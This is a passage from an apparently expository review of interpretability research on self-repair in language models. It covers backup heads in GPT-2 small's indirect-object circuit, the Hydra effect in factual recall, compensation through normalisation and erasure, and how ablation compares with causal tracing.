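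The effect on a single head can be just as large. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated name mover 9.9 in the intact model, the margin fell by 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect among the 144 heads. Restoring only that head's output in a run on a prompt with other names raised the margin by 2.58, the largest effect of any head.

### Whether "backup" is the right word

The word suggests a spare part that sits idle until something breaks. This describes the heads in GPT-2 small rather poorly.

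The backup heads already contribute 0.57 to the margin of the intact model, over a fifth of what the name movers contribute. Head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues cite as an example of a dormant backup, puts 29% of its attention on the correct name before any ablation. After ablation, its direct contribution triples, but only from 0.07 to 0.21.

Backup heads contribute gradually more as the name movers weaken, with no threshold at which they switch on. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Ahmad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the strength of the upstream signal. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion, and all seven contributed more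 as the signal weakened. They argue that the original ablation released a relationship already active in the intact model and did not recruit anything new.

McDougall and colleagues found a plausible source of this relationship in the weights. They calculated how a name mover's output, when it copies a given name, affects what later heads attend to, and found that it makes backup heads attend less to that name and negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore lets the backups attend to "Mary" and copy it. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that represents the predicted name hardly changed how most backups behaved, although one would expect that part to be the signal. Something else in the output must suppress them, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

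Outside the IOI task, the distinction between name movers and backups weakens further. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text the backups can move names even with nothing ablated. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers usually act on it first because they come earlier. The second experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Rushing and Nanda note that it is equivalent to zero-ablating everything between the two groups, including the name movers' own output. It therefore partly repeats the original knockout.

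GPT-2 small has many heads that can copy names, and copying by the earlier ones reduces copying by some of the later ones. This description is more accurate than "backup", but "backup" is still a convenient name for a head that contributes more once others are removed, provided that it does not imply a dedicated spare or a purpose.

### Heads that seem to have no backup

Not every head in the circuit has this protection. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. They suggest that these heads perform tasks so basic that the model always relies on the same heads for them.

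Gong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Ablating the circuit's induction heads reduced the margin by 1.34 and ablating the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.31, more than four times the reduction from ablating the name movers. This makes sense because these heads come earlier in the circuit, and the later name movers and backups, which could copy either name, are of little use without information about which one to avoid.

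There may still be some compensation for these heads. They act mainly by passing information to other heads, so the self-repair formula would miss most of any such compensation, as it does for MLP layers at the subject's position. A large loss after ablation shows only that any compensation was insufficient.

### Copying a name and recalling a fact

In the IOI task, the name movers and the backups all read the answer, "Mary", from the same earlier position in the prompt. None of them could supply the name if the prompt did not contain it. The backups are therefore additional heads reading a single copy of the name, and their existence is not evidence that the model stores any information twice.

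The closest parallel in factual recall is read-out. If several heads can extract the same attribute, as several can copy a name, ablating one will understate its contribution. A list of the heads responsible for a fact will also depend on which other heads were intact when the researcher tested each one.

The example is much less informative about where facts are stored. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLP layers, which contain the main early site of factual recall, largely unexamined. In preliminary tests, the model still did the task well after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they ablated all the layers after the first together. Either spare capacity among the MLP layers or many small contributions that add up would produce this pattern.

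A head can copy any name with the same weights, without having learned anything about Mary, but Geva and colleagues found that some of the heads that read out facts also seem to store them. Even the name movers may do more than copy. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which classifies heads from their weights alone, confirms that the three name movers copy names and the two negative ones suppress them, but finds that each of the five also implements many other relations. If a later head took over from one that held a fact in its weights, the later head might be reading the attribute from the subject's position, or it might hold a second copy of the association. The IOI task can't distinguish these possibilities, because copying a name requires no stored association.

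## The Hydra effect in factual recall

In the founding study of compensation in factual recall, published in 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ablated a language model's layers one at a time while it completed factual prompts. They found that a later attention layer often made up for part of the ablated layer's contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost, but concede that the name is not quite accurate because the compensation is, on average, only partial.

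### Design of the study

The model had 7 billion parameters, with 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers. Its architecture and training setup followed Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind language model, but with a training set scaled down to suit its smaller size. Each of the 1,209 prompts combined a subject with a relation, such as the baseball player Honus Wagner and "professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and colleagues name CounterFact as the source, but that dataset is far larger. The prompts may well have come from Known-Facts, a smaller file that Meng and colleagues also released, in which Ahmad and colleagues counted 1,209 records.

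For each prompt, the researchers ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn, always at the final token. They used resample ablation, which here meant replacing the layer's output with one from another factual prompt. Because a single replacement gives a noisy result, they averaged the effects over 15 different replacement prompts. The design involves over a million ablated runs in total.

The researchers measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct effect on this logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. The two effects correlated well only in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond. Ablating an early layer lowered the logit a lot even though the layer had almost no direct effect on it, which makes sense if early layers mainly provide input to later ones. Across most layers and prompts,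 though, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect predicted.

### Layer 18 and layer 20

To find out what made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. One of their examples works as follows:

1. In the intact run, attention layer 18 has a large positive direct effect on the top token.
2. The researchers replace the output of layer 18 at the final token with its outputs from other prompts. Its average direct effect falls to about zero.
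3. Earlier layers do not change, because they have already run.
4. The direct effect of attention layer 20 becomes much larger than it was in the intact run. The other later attention layers stay almost exactly as they were.
5. Many later MLP layers push the top token down less than before.

Attention layer 20 and the MLP layers compensate in different ways. Layer 20 adds more to the answer than it did before the ablation, while the MLP layers subtract less from it (reduced erasure). Layer 20's larger contribution could come from a second component that reads the attribute or from a second copy of the fact.

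It is also unclear how much of layer 18's function layer 20 replaces. Layer 20 may restore only the lost logit, or it may also supply information that other layers would have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues note that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once. They chose examples in which the ablated layer had a large direct effect and call this evidence "largely anecdotal", so they repeated the analysis for all layers and prompts.

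### Results across all the prompts

For each ablation, the researchers summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. Then, for each attention layer, they fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating this sum to the layer's direct effect before ablation.

The fit's slope and its variance explained are easy to confuse. The slope is the share of the lost logit that later layers restore, and the variance explained measures how consistently they restore that share. Suppose a layer adds 1, 2 and 3 logits to the answer on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.5, 1 and 1.5 after that layer is ablated. The direct effect then explains 100% of the variance, although later layers restore only half of the loss.

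The variance explained peaked at 92%, when layer 23 was ablated. On prompts where layer 23 contributed more to the answer, later layers changed by a correspondingly larger amount, but this doesn't mean they recovered 92% of the loss. Almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less, so the result is also poor evidence that one attention layer takes over from another. Attention layers played a considerably larger role when an earlier layer was ablated, but by layer 22 the MLP response was already the better predictor of the total.

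The slope was below one for every attention layer after layer 13, so compensation for these layers was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, later attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. (The 70% does not include any further change from normalisation.)

Some automated methods rank components by how much damage their ablation does. If compensation is stronger for some layers than for others, this ranking will differ from their order of importance in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues still think these methods can pick up some signal, because compensation is usually incomplete.

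The 70% figure probably does not carry over to other models or to single heads. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text in several model families, and report that their data contradict any rule such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%". The amount of repair varied between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Even some heads with large direct effects, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the damage from ablation, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that removing one head would give cleaner results.

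### Why dropout is not the explanation

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, in which case an ablation would resemble a condition that was common during training.

Google DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model without dropout, and without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers. The model compensated anyway, as the Pythia models do, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis.

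Dropout may nonetheless have strengthened the tendency in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression, one of the mechanisms behind self-repair in GPT-2 small, is weaker in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because Pythia differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. For example, Pythia uses separate matrices to convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, whereas GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both.

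*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting pattern in ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of the seven open model families studied, each layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining.

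Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, and they tentatively attribute its absence to the use of dropout in both designs. If they are right, dropout discourages one kind of opposition between layers. Ablation removes this opposition, so less of it would mean less compensation. Dropout could also encourage spare capacity, so its net effect could be to increase or decrease self-repair. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout and measuring self-repair in both.

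### Natural dropout and rival explanations

If dropout is not the cause, compensation is puzzling, because it appears to waste parameters on protecting a model against damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come during training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, might occasionally break a component. A network in which other components could compensate would suffer less, so training might favour it. They call this "natural dropout" and emphasise that it is a conjecture.

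Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A test would need to check whether training steps break components often enough to matter, and whether networks with more breakage develop more compensation. Later work has mostly proposed explanations that do not involve breakage.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a possible explanation for self-repair that they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If ablating a head prevents a correction, the error remains, and a later head capable of the same correction can make it. Self-repair could therefore occur without any part of the model having learned to respond to damage.

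As evidence, the researchers multiplied a head's output by three and added it to that head's input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the answer, and the reduction grew with the amount added. This suggests that some heads write a signal that their task no longer needs doing. The researchers regard this hypothesis as speculative, and they point out that it does not fit heads that seem to have no replacement.

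Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause of redundancy in the training data. In natural language, a property such as a document's topic influences many separate passages, so each passage provides its own evidence about the topic. They argue that a model learns separate components for separate pieces of evidence, and that these components are partly redundant because they all help infer the same thing.

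They tested this by training small transformers on two kinds of artificial data with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a single hidden variable influencing the whole sequence. Ablating individual heads produced clear compensation in the models trained with the hidden variable and almost none in the others. The difference was weaker for whole layers, which McGrath and colleagues had studied, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

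The experiment is some evidence that natural dropout doesn't fully explain self-repair. Gradient descent trained both sets of models, so accidental breakage should have encouraged compensation in both. But the simpler data may have left the network with less worth protecting.

The data explanation also has problems. A theorem by Rohweder and colleagues implies that ablating one redundant component leaves the answer's expected score at least as high as before. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a middle layer still lowered the score by about 30% of what that layer had contributed.

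Rohweder and colleagues also tracked the effect through the training of OLMo-1B, an open language model trained on natural text. Compensation appeared in the deeper layers early in training and later settled in the middle layers. However, they measured only the response of the layer immediately after the ablated one, so they would have missed a response like that of layer 20 to the ablation of layer 18.

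### Limits of the study

The most important limit of these results for locating facts is that McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the final token, where the model reads out the answer. Causal tracing places the main early site of recall in the MLP layers at the last subject token. An MLP layer uses the same weights at every position, but replacing its output at the final token doesn't change its output at the subject token, so the model could still retrieve the subject's attributes there in every ablated run.

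The 70% figure therefore mainly measures how well read-out survives damage. It does not show how many layers store the fact, except insofar as some heads at the final token also hold associations in their weights. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that research on the Hydra effect has mainly concerned the flow of information to the final token, and they instead test for redundancy at the subject's own tokens.

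Measuring whole layers also hides what individual heads do. The growth in layer 20 might come from one head or several, and a layer that seems unaffected might contain some heads whose contributions rose and others whose contributions fell. McGrath and colleagues list as open questions whether the same heads compensate on different prompts and what those heads respond to in the residual stream.

Finally, the study covers one model and one type of short prompt. Rushing and Nanda have since shown that self-repair is common on general text in other models, but they did not study factual recall separately.

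### Later tests in open models

No study appears to have repeated the full experiment in an open model, ablating every layer on factual recall prompts. Gupta and colleagues measured compensation in several open model families in 2026, but they used the indirect object identification task, which involves no stored facts.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the closest test on facts. They gave four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) statements about facts and asked whether each was true or false. They took the true statements from Known-Facts and paired each with a false one that differed only in the attribute. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs in the main experiments.

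In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations towards their values on the partner statement and measured how the contributions of later units changed. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably, 52 by offsetting the change and 16 by reinforcing it. Versions of the models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, responded in the same way.

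Compensation on prompts about facts is therefore not limited to one DeepMind model. But the ratio of 52 to 16 is not representative of the models as a whole, because the researchers selected units that write or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The task also differs from recall because the prompt already contains the attribute, and the model only has to classify the statement as true or false. The right answer is "true" for every true statement, whatever the fact, so the units that compensate may be restoring a general "true" or "false" answer without supplying any particular fact.

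## Compensation that needs no spare copy

An answer can survive an ablation even when no other component could have supplied it. The model's final normalisation may amplify the remaining signal, or a component that had been counteracting the ablated one may do so less. Both effects count as self-repair under the usual formula, but neither requires the model to store a fact twice or to have a second component that reads the stored copy.

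### Final normalisation

An ablation that shortens the final residual stream also lowers the normalisation scale $\sigma$, so every remaining contribution to the logit grows.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for the simplest case, a head with no other component after it. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $w$ the vector that belongs to the answer token. The ablation changes the head's output from $h$ to $h'$ and the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

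$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + h' - h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives their two-term formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the amplification of the whole original logit, and the second is the head's lost contribution, also amplified. Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, which here simplifies to $(\sigma/\sigma' - 1)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$.

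Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling makes up 38% of the loss because it acts on the entire logit, not just the head's share. If the head had contributed only 0.1, ablating it would have raised the logit by about 0.1.

Normalisation multiplies all the logits by practically the same factor, which widens the gaps between tokens without changing their order. This kind of repair can therefore hide part of a loss, but it can't bring back an answer that has fallen out of first place.

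The stream usually gets shorter because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. This is especially likely on tokens where a head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably predicting the same next token. Rushing and Nanda tested a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. One likely reason for the difference is that zero ablation puts nothing in place of the removed vector, while a resampled output adds some length of its own.

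Pythia-160M is convenient for this test because the attention heads and MLP layer in each of its layers work in parallel. No attention head or MLP layer comes after a head in the last layer, so any self-repair must come from normalisation. When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated one such head, the answer's logit sometimes went up even though the head had been supporting the answer. Zero ablation is not always so extreme; for one head in GPT-2 small, it changed the normalisation scale by about as much as the other two types of ablation did.

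Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers of several models. The figure depends on the filtering and clipping described earlier, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

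The share is smaller when researchers measure the difference between two logits. Gupta and colleagues measured the margin between the right and wrong names in the IOI task. In six Pythia models, normalisation offset 1% to 15% of the direct effect they removed. This makes sense because the rescaling acts on whatever quantity is measured, and the margin was only about 4 to 5 logits. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation slightly increased the damage once they had ablated more than about 140 heads.

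Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalisation made the backup heads in GPT-2 small stand out more clearly, so normalisation is not what makes them look like backups.

### Release of erasure

Some components routinely cancel part of what earlier ones wrote. In a simple example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to the answer's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also stops the later one from subtracting anything, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect is $x$ and its total effect is $0.3x$, so the formula gives a self-repair of $0.7x$, although nothing has replaced the early component.

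The cancellation counts as erasure only if the later component responds to the earlier one. Suppose instead that a third component, further upstream, causes both the +2 and the −1.4. Ablating the component that writes +2 would then leave the −1.4 in place, so the logit would fall by the full 2, with no self-repair. The two cases look the same in the intact model, so only an intervention can tell them apart.

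### Copy suppression

The best understood eraser is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues studied it on general text and found that its main job is to discourage the model from repeating words. They call this copy suppression, and it works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
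2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Much of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. They could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

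Copy suppression produces self-repair because ablating an early component that copies a word leaves less for head 10.7 to suppress. But the head also suppresses copying in the intact model, where it usually improves predictions. Without its direct contribution, GPT-2 small goes from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't know why such heads form, but we need not assume that they form to repair damage.

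The suppressors also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 has already suppressed a token, the other negative name mover, head 11.10, suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 leaves the token strongly predicted, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

Gupta and colleagues separated copy suppression from the response of backup heads experimentally. They removed the output of the heads that retrieve the name from the input of selected later heads only. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed the name less, which shows that they respond directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads hardly changed, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully ablated. Backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the model's computation, and their behaviour probably needs a different explanation.

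Copy suppression probably explains little of the self-repair in factual recall, because it requires the predicted token to have appeared earlier in the prompt. A prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" doesn't contain "Seattle". The erasure that McGrath and colleagues observed on factual prompts came mainly from MLP layers.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible for self-repair within MLP layers. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer, took the tokens on which that layer compensated most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. That neuron usually lowered the answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, an effect they call anti-erasure. The layer as a whole nearly always supported the answer, so an analysis of whole layers would have missed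 these opposing neurons.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 8 in layer 30 on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of that direct effect. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so if they had shared the repair evenly, each would have compensated for less than 0.01%.

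However, these few neurons explain only part of the repair. The researchers chose the top neuron separately for each token after seeing the results, which favours large values. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out. The repair from the top neurons can therefore add up to more than the repair from the whole layer. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was an eraser on average. The next ones down were mostly not opposing the answer before the ablation, so anti-erasure does not explain their contribution.

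The responsible neurons also differ between prompts. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an anti-erasure neuron found on one prompt may not matter on the next.

### Variation between tokens

Even when a head is clearly self-repaired on average, the amount of repair can vary widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of two such heads in Pythia-410M, and the repair ranged from very little to more than the head's entire direct effect.

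Some of this variation is expected from the mechanisms above. Repair by normalisation depends on the size of the whole logit, which can be large even when the head contributes little. Copy suppression depends on whether the predicted word has already appeared. Erasure by neurons depends on which neurons a prompt activates. None of these mechanisms repairs a fixed fraction of the ablated head's direct effect, so there is no reason to expect the percentage of repair to be constant.

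Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that later units are already coupled to the ablated one in the intact model and that ablation only reveals this coupling.

### Counterweights and the dose axis

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues needed to weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used the true-or-false task described earlier, in which each true statement has a false partner, and varied the one or two neurons that matter most for each model's answer. They call these neurons the core.

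Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, then for the true statement a dose of 1 leaves it at 6, a dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint of 4, and a dose of −1 swaps it to 2. At the midpoint, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1 it pushes towards the wrong verdict.

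For each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the unit was opposing the right verdict. They found that these contributions roughly follow

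$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ is the strength of the unit's coupling to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less to the right verdict when the core supports that verdict more strongly. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. The term "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, when the core carries no information about which statement is true. It must come from other sources. (The full version of the law allows it to differ between true and false statements.)

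One counterweight in Llama-3-8B, a neuron that suppresses words such as "lie" and "lying", has an "own" term of −0.015 and a slope of −0.032. According to the law, it contributes −0.047 logits in the intact model, −0.015 at a dose of 0, and +0.017 at a dose of −1. Its contribution becomes positive at −1 because the core is then pushing towards the wrong verdict, and a neuron that opposes the core will push towards the right one even if it has no information of its own about the fact. At a dose of 0, where the core's signal is missing, the neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less than in the intact model.

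The sizes vary a lot across models. The equivalent neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributes about −2.9 logits in the intact model, about sixty times as much as the one in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B, the most prominent counterweight restored 17% of the margin that the core swap removed on true statements and 25% on false ones.

Of the 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Their slopes differ reliably from zero, which shows that they respond to the core but not that the response is linear. To test linearity, the researchers fitted a line to each unit's responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the responses at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

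The data nevertheless show a small but measurable curvature. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, and a curve did better still. Beyond a dose of −1, most of the responses level off and the linear law no longer holds.

Some evidence also suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network and not a product of the experiment. In all four models, units whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The weights did not predict whether a unit would be a counterweight or a relay. The match also correlated about equally well with the unit's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope.

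Ahmad and colleagues checked one counterweight in each of three models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of its change. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's activation for another value instead of deleting it, so the residual stream did not have to get shorter. They note that their result does not carry over to deletion. Normalisation also can't explain why several counterweights changed sign, because a common scaling factor can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one.

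### Ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all be placed on the same axis. In the example with activations of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement. This is well past the value on the false statement, so zero ablation would reverse the neuron's signal and strengthen it rather than just remove it.

Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0 if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones. The dose for an individual pair can be far from 0, because it depends on the difference in the neuron's activation between the two statements, which is sometimes tiny. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. If resample ablation draws from the same balanced set, a true statement's replacement is about equally likely to come from another true statement, which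 leaves the signal roughly as it was, or from a false one, which reverses it.

This may be another reason self-repair looks so noisy, since ablating a component in the same way on every prompt perturbs the model by a different amount each time. It is harder to say how much of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results this explains, because they ablated whole attention heads on general text. A head's output can vary in many directions at once, so a single number can't describe the perturbation.

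### What the rival explanations predict

At least three mechanisms could explain why later components respond to an ablation. A backup may switch on when the main component fails. A coupling between the main component and later ones may have been active all along. Or, on the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream may hold a rough estimate of the answer, with each layer correcting some of the remaining error.

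In a made-up example, a researcher gradually weakens a component that normally adds 2 logits to the answer. In the first case, the backup switches on when less than a quarter of the signal is left. In the second, the coupled unit subtracts 0.7 logits for every logit the component adds. In the third, three later layers each correct 30% of the remaining error. The table gives the total rise in later contributions in each case, compared with the intact model.

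| Signal remaining | Backup that switches on | Standing coupling | Iterative correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.31 |

A complete ablation gives almost the same result whether the compensation comes from a backup, standing coupling, or iterative correction. Partial ablations can distinguish a backup from the other two, but not standing coupling from iterative correction, because both respond in proportion to how much is removed.

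The observations mostly count against a simple switch. Ahmad and colleagues' units responded gradually from the first reduction in dose. When they gradually weakened two of the name movers in GPT-2 small, most of the backup heads they could reach responded the same way. Many of the units were also active before any intervention, which one would not expect of a dormant backup.

Patrawala and colleagues found a similar pattern between whole layers. They scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal size and found that the next layer's opposition to it grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output completely, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly restoring it. They caution that this may be a separate form of self-repair, since such extreme changes put the model in states it never reaches in normal use.

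Ahmad and colleagues' curves are averages over many prompts, which weakens their evidence. If a unit switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt, the average would still rise gradually. Ruling this out would require plotting the response on individual prompts. Patrawala and colleagues plotted individual tokens and also found a gradual response, but they measured whole layers, not single units.

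Choosing between standing coupling and iterative correction is harder. Rushing and Nanda point out that models build up their predictions over many layers and can remain fairly accurate without the last layer, which fits iterative correction. The heads mentioned earlier that contribute less when they receive their own output as input also fit, but other heads contribute more, which iterative correction does not predict.

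McDougall and colleagues' results are a further problem for the hypothesis. If backup heads were correcting the model's current prediction, they should respond to the part of the residual stream that represents the predicted name, but most of them hardly do. Rushing and Nanda's version could accommodate this because it allows for a separate signal that a task still needs doing. Nobody has identified such a signal, and without one the hypothesis is difficult to test.

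The backup heads are also hard to explain on the coupling account. Gupta and colleagues' backups hardly responded when the retrieval heads' output was missing only from the backups' own inputs. If there is a standing coupling between the two, it must run through other components. Such indirect routes can also distort the response. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small did not follow Ahmad and colleagues' law at first, because its contribution fell and then rose as they reduced the dose. It followed the law once they also controlled head 10.7, through which much of the signal had been reaching 11.10.

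Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest that correction is selective. The next layer almost completely reversed some of the main directions in the previous layer's output and reinforced others by about half. The researchers propose, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. This would be a form of iterative inference implemented by standing couplings, so both explanations could be correct.

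### How far the counterweight result extends

Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has one explanation goes further than their evidence. They studied one task in detail, in which the model gives one of two answers at a single position. They did not measure what share of all self-repair their selected units account for. Thirteen of the 81 units had no reliable slope, although six of these narrowly missed the threshold.

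The test on GPT-2 small is a useful check because other researchers had already chosen the task and identified the heads. The seven heads that followed the law were all counterweights, but head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as large as the next largest. Two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. So on this task the law mostly describes copy suppression and applies much less to the backup heads.

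Factual recall is harder to fit on a single axis than a true-or-false verdict, which has one relevant contrast and so gives every later unit the same dose. A prompt that asks for a city has thousands of possible answers, and changing a component's output from "Seattle" to "Paris" may be a large change for one later unit and no change for another. Ahmad and colleagues show that under their linear model each later unit would then have its own dose, but they did not test this experimentally. They leave open whether the law holds when a model has to produce the attribute itself.

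## What ablation misses and what causal tracing misses

Ablation can miss a redundant component because it removes only that component from a run in which every alternative still works, so the alternatives can compensate for the loss. Causal tracing restores one state in a run where the corruption has disabled the alternatives too, so they can't mask its contribution. Tracing is therefore better at finding components that can each supply the answer alone, but worse at finding components that must work together, because restoring one leaves the others broken.

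### Three examples with two inputs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a toy transformer in which two attention heads feed a single unit. A working head outputs 1 and an ablated head outputs 0. The unit receives the sum $s$ of the two outputs, and its function determines how the heads combine:

- OR: the unit outputs $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$, which is 1 if at least one head works.
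- AND: the unit outputs $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$, which is 1 only if both heads work.
- ADDER: the unit outputs $\text{ReLU}(s)$, which is just the sum. In this version the second head outputs 1.5.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The ablation test starts with both heads working and disables one, while the restoration test starts with both disabled and repairs one.

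| | Output with both heads | Loss from ablating head 1 | Loss from ablating head 2 | Gain from restoring head 1 | Gain from restoring head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the OR model, the two ablation effects add up to 0 and the two restoration effects add up to 2, although the output is 1. In the AND model, the ablation effects add up to 2 and the restoration effects add up to 0, so ablation can overstate contributions as well as understate them. The two methods agree only in the ADDER model, where each method's effects add up to the output.

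### What a search by each method recovers

Chen and colleagues use "noising" for ablation with values from a corrupted run and "denoising" for restoration. They state two corollaries about automated searches for the circuit behind a behaviour.

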